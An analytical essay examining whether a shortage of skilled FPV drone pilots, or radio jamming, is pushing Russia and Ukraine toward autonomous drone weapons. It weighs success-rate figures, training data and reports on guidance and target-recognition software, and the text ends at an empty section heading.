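# The shortage of skilled drone pilots and the move toward autonomous weapons in the Russia-Ukraine war

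## How FPV drones are flown, and why a pilot shortage might lead to autonomy

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show live video from the camera and steers the drone into its target. Ukrainian volunteers began assembling them from racing drones after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and Russian forces soon copied them. *Evolution Not Revolution*, a 2024 report by Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives their price as $400 to $700 each, compared with about $369,000 for an American Javelin anti-tank missile, and their range as about six miles (10 km). Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous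 Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Nearly all of these drones need a human pilot. Several analysts of the war argue that skilled pilots are scarce, that radio jamming makes even skilled pilots miss, and that both armies therefore have reason to let software do more of the flying, aiming and target selection. Taken far enough, this would produce weapons that choose their own targets, which is why the pilot shortage matters to the wider debate about autonomous weapons.

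### Flying by hand

The DJI Mavic, a Chinese-made camera drone that both armies use for scouting, stabilises itself and automates much of its flight. Ukrainian soldiers call it the "iPhone of drones". An FPV drone lacks this automation, so its pilot has to control four things by hand at the same time: pitch (tilting the drone forward or back), roll (tilting it to one side), yaw (turning it to face left or right) and throttle (the power of the rotors). These controls interact. To speed up, the pilot tilts the drone forward, which makes the rotors push air partly backwards instead of straight down. At a tilt of 45 degrees, only about 71 percent of their thrust holds the drone up, so it sinks unless the pilot increases the throttle.

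The video also reaches the pilot late. Bondar puts the signal delay at two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Bondar is the only source for that figure, and it probably describes bad conditions. CNAS reported that pilots have steered FPV drones through the open doors of armoured vehicles, and it is hard to see how they could do that with video three seconds old. But even a much shorter delay would matter in a fast dive.

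Moving targets are even harder to hit, and the direction of approach makes a large difference. If a drone flying at 100 km/h chases a truck driving at 40 km/h, it closes the gap at 60 km/h, and the pilot has some time to react when the truck turns. If they approach head-on, the gap closes at 140 km/h, and the pilot has to guess where the truck will be. If the truck crosses the drone's path from the side, the pilot has to keep correcting the aim throughout the approach.

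Pilots rarely work alone. Early in 2024, Pettyjohn reported that most drones needed two people, one to steer and one to handle navigation and communications. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Bondar and Matt Mande counted three to six people for a single FPV hit, including an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. The two counts cover different jobs, so they do not show that crews have grown. An unarmed surveillance drone with its own pilot typically flies along to find the target and check the damage afterwards. All these people have to stay within a few miles of the drone, close enough for the enemy to hunt them.

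### How jamming cuts the link

An FPV drone depends on radio to receive the pilot's commands and send back video. A jammer broadcasts a strong signal on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the real one. The pilot cannot steer if the commands stop reaching the drone, and cannot see where it is going if the video stops.

Russian units jam in two ways, according to Bondar's CSIS study. Large equipment with its own generators disrupts signals over wide areas. Small portable jammers protect a single valuable object, such as a tank or a gun, within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. The small jammers work because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A jammer 250 metres from a drone is 20 times closer than a pilot 5 km away, so if both transmit at the same power in open air, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger when it reaches the drone.

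A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 200 to 300 metres in about 7 to 11 seconds. The pilot would use those seconds to line up on a weak point or follow a turning target, so a local jammer takes away the pilot's control when skill matters most.

Jamming is limited because it also disrupts the side that uses it. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, complained that Ukrainian jammers often interfered with Ukrainian drones. CNAS found that Russian forces have had to switch off their jammers for their own offensives, which gave Ukrainian pilots periods when they could fly. But dense jamming could be crippling. Around Bakhmut in spring 2023, Ukrainian soldiers reported that their camera quadcopters flew only 500 metres before they lost control. Hills and buildings can also block the signal between pilot and drone.

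### The argument in steps

Different authors stress different parts of the case for a link between pilots and autonomy. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Small attack drones have become a main weapon of both armies.
2. Whether such a drone hits its target depends heavily on the skill of its pilot.
3. Skilled pilots take a long time to train and are hard to replace.
4. Jamming defeats good pilots as well as poor ones.
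5. An army therefore gains from software that flies drones, recognises targets or coordinates several drones at once.

The first four steps are empirical. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about people and can be tested against the interviews and personnel figures in the next section. Step 4 can be tested against the record of drones in combat, in the section after that. Step 5 is an inference that holds only if the software works well enough at the front, which can also be tested against the combat record, and armies cannot get the same result more cheaply by training more pilots. The section on official positions and legal arguments covers what would follow for the rules on autonomous weapons.

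Step 1 is now the least disputed, though it was open to doubt when the argument first appeared. In February 2024, CNAS still considered drones more important for scouting and finding artillery targets than for striking, and held that even large numbers of small drones could not match artillery fire. By 2026, Bondar and Mande at CSIS estimated that drones carried out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. That figure doesn't measure how much of the damage drones cause, but it is high enough to make the supply of pilots important.

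### Who has made it

Pettyjohn's February 2024 study contrasts FPV drones with modern anti-tank missiles, which are "fire-and-forget": the soldier picks a target and launches, and the missile guides itself. An FPV drone has no such guidance, so its pilot "must be very skilled" to hit the vulnerable parts of an armoured vehicle. A month later, in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, Pettyjohn (2024) wrote that not everyone can learn to fly these drones, and that Ukrainian developers were working on software that would lock onto a target and finish the attack after jamming had cut the link. Such software could defeat jamming, one of the best defences against FPV drones, and might also ease "training bottlenecks". The February study drew on published material and interviews with American and NATO officials and other experts, but included no field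 research in Ukraine.

Bondar's version of the argument, a year later, starts from numbers, because Russia has far more soldiers. The Ukrainian officials Bondar interviewed described taking their soldiers out of direct combat as a matter of survival. On this view, autonomy is a way to conserve a limited force. Bondar also makes the point about skill, that many more soldiers can use drones that fly their own final approach. Ukraine had not written this aim into any formal strategy, and Bondar's interviewees included companies that sell the software, so the study is better evidence of what Ukrainian officers and manufacturers want than of what they have achieved.

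Bondar made the argument about staffing more bluntly with Mande in 2026. They listed the three to six people involved in one FPV hit and concluded that "software is the only way out". That is too strong, because an army can also move soldiers from other jobs into drone units, or keep its drones for fewer and better targets. Both options have drawbacks, but anyone arguing for automation has to show that its drawbacks are smaller.

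Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is the best-known proponent of this argument and has a financial interest in the outcome. In *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that CNAS republished in August 2025, Greg Grant and Schmidt (2025) wrote that a unit's power now depends on "its number of skilled drone operators" and its ability to use drones at scale. Schmidt discloses in the essay that he has invested in companies that supply drones to Ukraine. Gardels, in *AI & Drones*, a 2026 interview with Schmidt, names two ventures through which Schmidt has helped develop AI-powered drones for Ukraine, White Stork and Swift Beat. Schmidt has visited Ukraine many times since 2022 and knows drone commanders there, but because he sells a remedy for the pilot shortage, the claim that there is one needs support from people without a financial interest.

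### Two shortages, and what could ease them

The phrase "number of skilled drone operators" combines two separate problems, a shortage of skill and a shortage of people. A brigade with 50 drones ready to fly and 50 crews, of which only ten can hit a moving truck, would have a skill shortage. If the same brigade had only ten crews, all of them excellent, it would have a headcount shortage, and 40 drones would stay on the ground.

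Software could help with either, but each would need different software. The forms of automation under discussion range from limited help at the end of a flight to a weapon that needs no further human input after launch.

| Rung | What the software does | What people still do | Shortage it could ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Flies the last part of the attack | Fly to the area and select the target | Skill |
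| Automatic target recognition | Detects, classifies and tracks possible targets | Fly, and decide what to attack | Skill, and some headcount if fewer people need to watch video |
| One-to-many control | Flies each drone between commands | One person directs several drones | Headcount |
| Swarm | Lets drones communicate and divide tasks among themselves | Set the task and approve attacks | Headcount |
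| Autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets | Prepare and activate the weapon | Both |

At the lowest level of autonomy, the pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, a red square then appeared around a truck, and one algorithm tracked the truck in the picture while another flew the drone. If the pilot locks on before the drone enters the jammer's range of 200 to 300 metres, the drone can continue the attack even if it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot also no longer needs to make the hardest corrections by hand.

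Terminal guidance does not change the number of people needed to launch a drone, but it can increase the number of targets they hit. Suppose a crew flies eight drones a day and a quarter of them hit. Software that doubles the hit rate gives the same crew four hits instead of two, which helps a commander who is short of people. But a crew can fly only so many drones in a day, and once most of them hit, better guidance can add little. Increasing the crew's output further requires one person to direct several drones. Even that saves less labor than it might seem to, because the engineer still has to prepare a payload for every drone, whether a person or software flies it.

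The top rung differs from the others because it depends on who chooses the target, not on how advanced the drone is. Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and the directive lists terminal guidance onto such a target as an example. A large swarm whose operators select every target is therefore not autonomous. A single cheap drone would be autonomous if it had orders to find and attack any tank of one model, because a model is not a specific group in the way that a particular formation of tanks is.

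That is an American definition, and other governments can use their own. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have not agreed on one. The American text may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

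Jamming and the pilot shortage both give armies a reason to adopt terminal guidance, so its spread is weak evidence of which is driving the change. An army with plenty of skilled pilots would still want it to counter local jammers. Fibre-optic drones help a little in distinguishing the two motives, because a pilot steers them through a thin cable that jamming cannot affect. They solve the link problem but still need a pilot. One-to-many control distinguishes the motives better, because a lack of people gives an army a reason to put one person in charge of ten drones, while jamming does not.

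## Interviews and personnel figures: how scarce skilled pilots are

### How often hand-flown drones succeed

Ukrainian soldiers say that good pilots hit far more often than poor ones, as the argument requires, though the success rates they give vary widely. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80 percent of FPV drones fail to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operator. They had visited five brigades and several assault units on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts in November 2024 and January 2025. They call the paper a series of field notes, "not an academic study".

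Front-line operators told CSIS for its March 2025 study that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. The study's summary puts the ordinary rate at 10 to 20 percent and doesn't explain the difference. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is*, a blog post that reproduces part of an interview, gives higher rates: 70 to 80 percent for the best pilots, 40 to 50 percent for middling ones and as little as 20 percent for beginners.

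Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, kept statistics on one FPV team's sorties during six months as a foreign volunteer in the Donbas. The drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43 percent of sorties. Including hits that failed to explode raises the success rate to about 53 percent. The team also turned down many requests because of weather, faults or interference, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent.

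Destroying a target is harder than hitting it. The charge weighs at most 1.5 kg, and most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable bomber drone had already struck. Fewer than one in ten were precision strikes that only an FPV drone could have made. RUSI's and CSIS's figures may therefore reflect similar performance. If 20 to 40 percent of drones reach their targets and somewhat under half of those achieve what the crew wanted, the success rate is close to CSIS's 10 to 15 percent. This is a guess, because CSIS does not define success alongside its figures.

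Estimates of the gap between good and ordinary pilots are more consistent than estimates of the success rates themselves. Skilled operators succeed two to five times as often as operators in general, according to CSIS, and the best pilots succeed about four times as often as beginners, according to the blog. A force short of skilled pilots therefore needs many more crews to get the same number of hits. Getting 100 hits takes 800 flights at a success rate of 12.5 percent, but only 250 at 40 percent. If each crew flies eight drones a day, getting those hits in one day takes 100 crews at the lower rate and about 31 at the higher. Some of the gap probably reflects the better drones and support that the best pilots get, so training alone might not close it.

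### Why the others fail

CSIS lists four causes of failure: the human factor (difficult controls, delayed video, stress), jamming, the radio horizon (hills and buildings that block the signal) and moving targets. CSIS doesn't estimate how much each contributes, and interviews could hardly show this. A pilot who follows a truck behind a hill and into a jammer's range faces all four at once. When the picture disappears, the crew often can't tell whether a jammer, the hill or a broken transmitter cut the signal, and they usually can't inspect the wreck because it is in enemy territory. Interviewees also have reasons to prefer some explanations. A pilot may find it easier to blame jamming than a clumsy approach, and a company that sells guidance software benefits if buyers think that flying by hand is hopeless.

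A log of individual flights does better. Jajcay's figures allow a rough division, in which the last row is simply what remains.

| Outcome | Per 100 sorties flown |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43 |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31 |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | About 10 |
| Another drone's signal interfered | At least 3 |
| Ukrainian jammers came on without warning | About 3 |
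| Everything else, including pilot error, collisions and dead batteries | About 10 |

Pilot error can explain the failure of at most about 10 in 100 sorties here, or roughly one failure in six. Eliminating it would have raised the team's success rate from 43 to about 53 percent, while full protection from enemy jamming could have raised the rate to as much as 74 percent. Defective equipment, which is missing from CSIS's list, also mattered. Duds alone caused about as many failed sorties as everything in the last row, and a quarter of the team's drones had faults that stopped them from taking off.

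The log covers one team in one heavily jammed sector, and its commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly on. The team's targets were also easier than most, since many had already been hit. Skill and signal loss are hard to separate, because a good pilot who expects to lose the video feed near the ground can line the drone up early and let it coast in. Still, the log is the only evidence here that includes a count of causes, and it suggests that jamming leads to far more failures than lack of skill does.

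### Ukraine's pilots

Ukrainian drone pilots begin with 51 days of basic military training, according to *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a paper for LSE IDEAS, a think tank at the London School of Economics. An army FPV course then lasts close to two months, compared with 39 days for the Mavic, according to two instructors in the Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?*, which draws on interviews from May 2026. In one front-line brigade, a new pilot needs about three more months under supervision before flying most missions alone. Training an FPV pilot this way takes about six and a half months in total, though the trainee spends the last three with a combat crew.

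Training standards seem to have risen. Jajcay described a five-week basic course of doubtful quality, and most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped it and learned on the job. By spring 2026, learning on the job had become the exception, according to the Kyiv Post. The instructors said that few students fail, which seems at odds with Pettyjohn's remark that not everyone can learn to fly these drones. But the instructors send some graduates to their units with a warning that these pilots need more practice.

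Ukraine does not publish how many drone pilots it has. According to official statements, about 80,000 people are involved in drone operations, and about 15,000 of them serve in the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone warfare. Pilots and commanders who spoke to the Kyiv Post estimated that 25,000 to 40,000 people were actively flying.

Whether that is too few pilots depends on how many drones they have to fly. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a 2026 study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians, puts Ukraine's average consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month, or five to eight per pilot. Matlack and Gill expect Ukraine to make seven million drones in 2026. Even if pilots used all of them, each would fly only 15 to 23 a month, less than one a day. In good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes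 from request to impact.

By these averages, Ukraine has enough people to fly its drones. The averages are crude, because many pilots fly reusable scouting drones and crews lose hours to darkness, weather and jamming. But more pilots would not remove some of those limits. Jajcay reported that in busy sectors as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of radio frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one.

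Skilled pilots seem scarcer than personnel. A June 2026 Radio Svoboda headline, *Сили безпілотних систем* ("Unmanned Systems Forces"), credits that branch with 35 percent of the targets hit, although it has only 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military personnel. Comparing it with other drone units is fairer. If the branch's 15,000 people account for 35 percent of hits, and the other 65,000 people in drone work account for at most the remaining 65 percent, the branch hits at least 2.3 times as many targets per person. Better equipment and better targets may explain some of that difference. Commanders also move their best crews around. Korshak (2026), in *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, ‘Ace’ Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks*, described a concentration of them against the supply lines to Crimea and judged that probably no army had ever faced so many skilled drone pilots. Other sectors could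 still have too few.

Ukraine's shortage of infantry is separate from its shortage of pilots. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) described a front line that machines increasingly hold. A lack of infantry gives Ukraine a reason to use more drones, but those drones may still need pilots. Near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS noted that people steered the machines remotely, so the attack still relied on operators.

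Drone crews and the infantry also compete for the same people, so moving soldiers from the trenches to drone crews eases the pilot shortage but worsens the infantry shortage. Civilians can sign contracts that guarantee them drone work, and serving soldiers can retrain. In September, Katola (2026) reported in *Foreign volunteers retrain as drone operators as Ukraine's battlefield changes* that some Westerners who had come to fight on the ground were learning to fly FPV drones. Stanovych (2026) reported in *Second drone brigade in two months* that Ukraine was by then forming its second new drone brigade of the year.

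The biggest gap in the evidence is pilot losses, for which public figures are lacking on both sides. Both armies treat drone operators as priority targets, according to the Dignitas Fund, a Ukrainian charity, and Ukraine keeps the locations of its flight schools secret for that reason. The need for new pilots depends heavily on the loss rate. A force of 30,000 pilots would need 300 replacements a month if it lost 1 percent of them monthly, and 1,500 if it lost 5 percent. Three large charities told Matlack and Gill that they had trained more than 250,000 people since 2022, several times the number of active pilots, but that total includes engineers and mission planners, so it doesn't show whether the schools are keeping up with losses.

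### Russia's recruitment drive

Russia's shortage is easier to measure because its recruitment plan became public. IStories' *Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) drew on Defence Ministry documents that colleges and local authorities had put on their websites. The ministry wanted 78,800 people for its new drone branch by the end of 2026. It planned to recruit 58,000 students, graduates of drone courses, former aviation personnel and women with relevant training, sign contracts with 10,800 conscripts, and transfer 10,000 people from other units.

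Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has described a similar expansion, from 80,000 to 165,000 people, according to UNN's *Russia plans to double the number of drone units*. These are planned staffing levels, so some posts may stay unfilled, and they cover the whole branch, including engineers and ground-robot crews, not only pilots.

The best-known claim that Russia is falling short in recruiting drone pilots comes from a Ukrainian drone operator, Dmytro Putiata. In the Kyiv Independent's May 2026 analysis, *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, he says that Russia recruited only 16 percent of its student target in four months. That is about half the necessary pace if he means an annual target, or about a sixth of it if he means a four-month target. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, carried a claim that Russia had found about 2,000 students,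 mostly poor performers facing expulsion, even though at least 91 universities and 112 vocational schools had taken part in the campaign.

Ukrainian soldiers and state media have an interest in making Russia look weak, but other reporting fits their account. Reuters' *Russia woos students for its drone forces in Ukraine* (2026) describes documents offering students large payments, and quotas for companies in the Ryazan region to sign up workers for the army. IStories found that some students had signed under pressure. Recruiters promised them a year of service far from the front, but the contracts ran indefinitely and let the army move them to the infantry. A student with technical skills and other prospects has good reason to refuse. These reports don't show how many people joined, and Putiata's figure covers only the early months of the recruitment drive.

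A lack of training places could hold Russia back even if it found the recruits. In December 2025 the ministry counted 61 organisations that could take about 1,600 trainees at a time for the first of three stages. If 58,000 recruits went through those places in a year, each could stay for only about ten days. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that volunteer schools such as Project Archangel, which operates in about 20 Russian cities, typically need two to three months. If the first stage took that long, 1,600 places would produce 6,400 to 9,600 graduates a year. The ministry may have added schools since, and some recruits already know how to fly. DroneXL (2026) reported a plan to train 70,000 people during the year, with combat veterans as instructors.

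Russia's training system is nevertheless a strength. Bondar based that study on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts. It describes how the ministry created Rubicon, an elite drone unit, in August 2024 and had its operators set up schools near the front and teach while they continued to fight. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt improvements in Russian tactics. But by May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent, rapid expansion had made Rubicon less elite and lowered its entry standards, and many ordinary formations had lost their own drone units to the new branch. Russia may therefore be adding personnel at the expense of skill.

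Russia has fewer drone personnel than its own target requires, but that target would roughly double the drone branch in a year. Russia could miss it badly and still end the year with more pilots than it had at the start. The often-quoted figure of one million drone specialists by 2030 is an even poorer measure of military need, because it is Russia's forecast for a drone sector that includes civilian industry.

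### Training as an alternative to autonomy

If skill is the scarcer resource, better training might achieve some of what armies want from software. RUSI's Watling told Forces News that "the pilots, the pilot training" need much more attention. Molloy makes recommendations to Australia and its allies in four areas, one of which is training and workforce planning. Matlack and Gill, who interviewed Ukrainian trainers, soldiers and manufacturers in the third quarter of 2025, go furthest. They want European armies, companies and civilian groups to build a joint training system modelled on Ukraine's.

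Their headline figure is that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. They attribute it to Ukrainian military experts in one place and call it a common estimate in their interviews in another, but both footnotes cite the same anonymous interviewee, INDIA, who works for a drone manufacturer. Kirichenko (2025), in *Ukraine’s drone war lesson for Europe*, quotes Maria Berlinska, the head of a drone training project, who attributes up to 90 percent of success to the training of the team. No method is given for either figure, and both come from people whose organisations benefit when armies take training seriously.

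It is also unclear what such a percentage could mean. A strike fails unless the drone works, the radio link holds and the pilot can aim. Suppose the link holds in half of all flights and the pilot hits in half of those. Doubling either figure doubles the number of hits, so neither the link nor the pilot has a fixed share of the success. It is more useful to compare how much an army would gain by improving each. Judging by Jajcay's log, that team, at least, would probably have gained more from a better link.

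Training can still help a good deal. *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) notes that experienced operators routinely fly FPV drones 15 to 25 km, while a novice may struggle to fly even a few. Training can also be cheap. Six Ukrainian developers built a simulator for about $50,000 that reproduces wind, drift and the loss of signal near a jammer, and army units now use it widely. Ukrainian schools have about one instructor for every ten students, so a veteran who leaves the front to teach two-month courses could train up to 60 basic pilots a year.

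Those would be beginners, however, and nearly all of the more than 50 people who spoke to the Kyiv Post said long combat experience was the key to real skill. That experience is slow to gain and is lost when a pilot dies. It also becomes outdated. Matlack and Gill estimate that a drone made today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months, about as long as it takes to train a civilian to fly alone.

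## Drones in combat: what automation replaces and how well it works

### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance takes over the hardest part of the pilot's job, steering the drone through the last seconds before impact. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a drone with this function, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot flew the drone with a control stick and picked a target on the video monitor, a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car.

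The software takes control for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 km/h. On a 10 km flight, which takes six minutes at that speed, the pilot still flies 95 percent of the way and also has to find the target. A company's own test on a dirt road shows how the system works, but not how often it hits its target at the front.

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9, which can follow targets moving at up to 80 km/h, was one of the most widely used guidance systems. It also helps with jamming farther from the target, because the pilot can fix the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies straight through the jammed area, then resume control on the other side. It will usually hit a tank, but not necessarily where a small charge does the most damage, so a good pilot still has an advantage against armour.

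Russia mass-produces the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, with terminal guidance. The operator picks a target, and the software follows it as a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a truck. According to Bondar, all mass-produced versions have this function. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which are far more expensive.

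It is unclear how much the Lancet steers itself. One operator described switching on an AI feature called "Ira" for the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied video of a Lancet strike on a fast naval drone told CSIS that a person was probably steering. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

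Ukrainian units adopted terminal guidance, dropped it and later returned to it. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the guidance company Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use to March 2024. He says interest had collapsed by June because another company had sold cheap kits without training and soldiers saw them fail. Sakharchuk competes with that company, but his account, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, is consistent with the purchasing figures. In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones built that year.

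The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, itself a sceptical article, describes terminal guidance as fairly standard on FPV drones, and by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using the TFL-1. The share of all FPV drones that carry such software remains unclear. Two earlier assessments are now out of date for terminal guidance. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw".

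### Success rates and drones per hit

Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS also reports that a target that used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two. These claims are nearly the same. If every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, the reported rates imply an average of 5 to 10 drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it.

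| Who or what steers at the end | Success rate | Drones per hit | Cost of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 12.5% | 8 | $4,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Software | 75% | 1.3 | $760 |

The costs assume $500 for a drone and $70 for a guidance module, roughly what The Fourth Law charges.

Replacing ordinary pilots with highly skilled ones saves 5.5 drones per hit, and software saves another 1.2, so skill accounts for most of the drones saved. Software adds more to the success rate, which rises by 27.5 percentage points with highly skilled pilots and by another 35 with software. Some of the software's gain must come from overcoming problems that skill can't fix, such as a lost signal.

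Jajcay's log of one team's flights supports the same conclusion. Eliminating every pilot error would have raised that team's success rate to about 53 percent. To reach 70 percent, software would also have had to prevent more than half of the losses to enemy jamming. If the CSIS figures are right, much of software's advantage probably comes from resisting jamming.

The reported success rates for drones with guidance software may well be too high. They come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the software, and nobody seems to have compared the same crews on the same kinds of target with and without it. Units may save guided drones for large vehicles in open country, which are easier to hit by any method. The study also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Its claim that the software makes success three to four times more likely fits only a starting rate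 of about 20 percent, since going from 12.5 to 75 percent would be a sixfold increase.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent, though he called the results preliminary. CSIS had also interviewed Azhnyuk, so the two sources are not fully independent.

The formula is also too simple, because attempts against the same target tend to fail together. Suppose half of all targets have a jammer, and each drone has a 5 percent chance of hitting a target with a jammer and a 20 percent chance of hitting one without. With equal numbers of attempts at each kind, the average success rate is 12.5 percent, which the formula converts to 8 drones per hit. But hitting one target of each kind takes 25 drones on average, 20 for the target with a jammer and 5 for the other, or 12.5 per hit. Software that works despite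 the jammer would then save more drones than the table suggests.

Soldiers' willingness to pay for the software is also evidence of how well it works. At the prices above, a $70 module pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 12.5 percent to 14.3 percent. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, put the cost of a simple system at about $150, which would pay for itself at a success rate of 16.3 percent. Soldiers refused to keep paying in 2024, so the success rate with the software they had must have been far below 75 percent. The software's later spread suggests that it has improved, but doesn't show by how much.

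Autonomous functions also shorten training less than the reported figures suggest. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use these functions in 30 minutes to a day, compared with about two months for an army FPV course. But as long as pilots have to fly to the target area by hand, they still need most of that course. The shorter training could replace it only if software also handled the other 95 percent of the flight.

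### Fibre-optic drones as a test

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming but do not ease the pilot shortage, and their cable has serious drawbacks: it can snag, it limits the drone's range and it can lead the enemy back to the pilot (Macaulay, 2026, *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot*).

Both armies wanted fibre-optic drones anyway. Russia began using them in 2024 and relied on them to retake most of the territory that Ukraine had captured in the Kursk region. By June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, both sides had turned to fibre-optic drones after having trouble with machine vision, and Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting".

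Fibre-optic drones resist jamming but still need one pilot per flight, so the rush for them suggests that jamming was a more urgent problem than the shortage of good pilots in 2024 and 2025. Macaulay also considers jamming "arguably" the bigger driver of autonomy, and reports that it stops roughly nine in ten hand-flown FPV drones where it is most intense. Jajcay's team lost 31 in 100 in a heavily jammed sector, so the nine-in-ten figure probably applies to the worst places.

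The armies' choice of cable guidance is weak evidence of what they would prefer if guidance software were good, because they could buy only what worked. Cable-guided weapons were decades old, while the software was still unreliable. A cable also keeps the picture clear until impact, which makes the pilot's job easier and so may relieve the skill shortage a little.

Goncharuk observed that Ukrainian companies concentrated on software for the final approach, while Russia expanded its use of fibre-optic cable. A greater shortage of pilots in Ukraine could explain this difference, but so could other factors, such as Russia's greater capacity for centralised mass production. Russia did choose software for the Molniya drone, on which a long cable would have reduced range and payload.

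### Target recognition

Automatic target recognition would take over a different task, spotting and identifying the target in the video. Manufacturers report long recognition ranges. CSIS reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, says its software recognises infantry, vehicles, artillery and air defences, and locks on from 1 km away.

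People who have used or tested such systems at the front tend to be less impressed. The manufacturer who called machine vision raw also said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, told Euromaidan Press that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found the software most useful when the target was already burning. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026) that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

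Better software will not solve all of these problems, because some come from the hardware. A small drone can carry only a small computer, since extra weight leaves less capacity for explosives and battery. On a cheap camera, a distant target may cover only a few pixels. Much of Ukraine's combat footage also comes from cheap analogue cameras. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on this footage can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The inability to distinguish soldiers from civilians matters most if nobody checks the software's choice of target.

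Reports from late 2026 are more favourable. A soldier quoted by Radio Svoboda in October said that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away, even when the pilot may not see it, and marks it with a small square. This is only one account, but it comes from someone who uses the system, and the range matches the one CSIS had reported.

### One pilot, several drones

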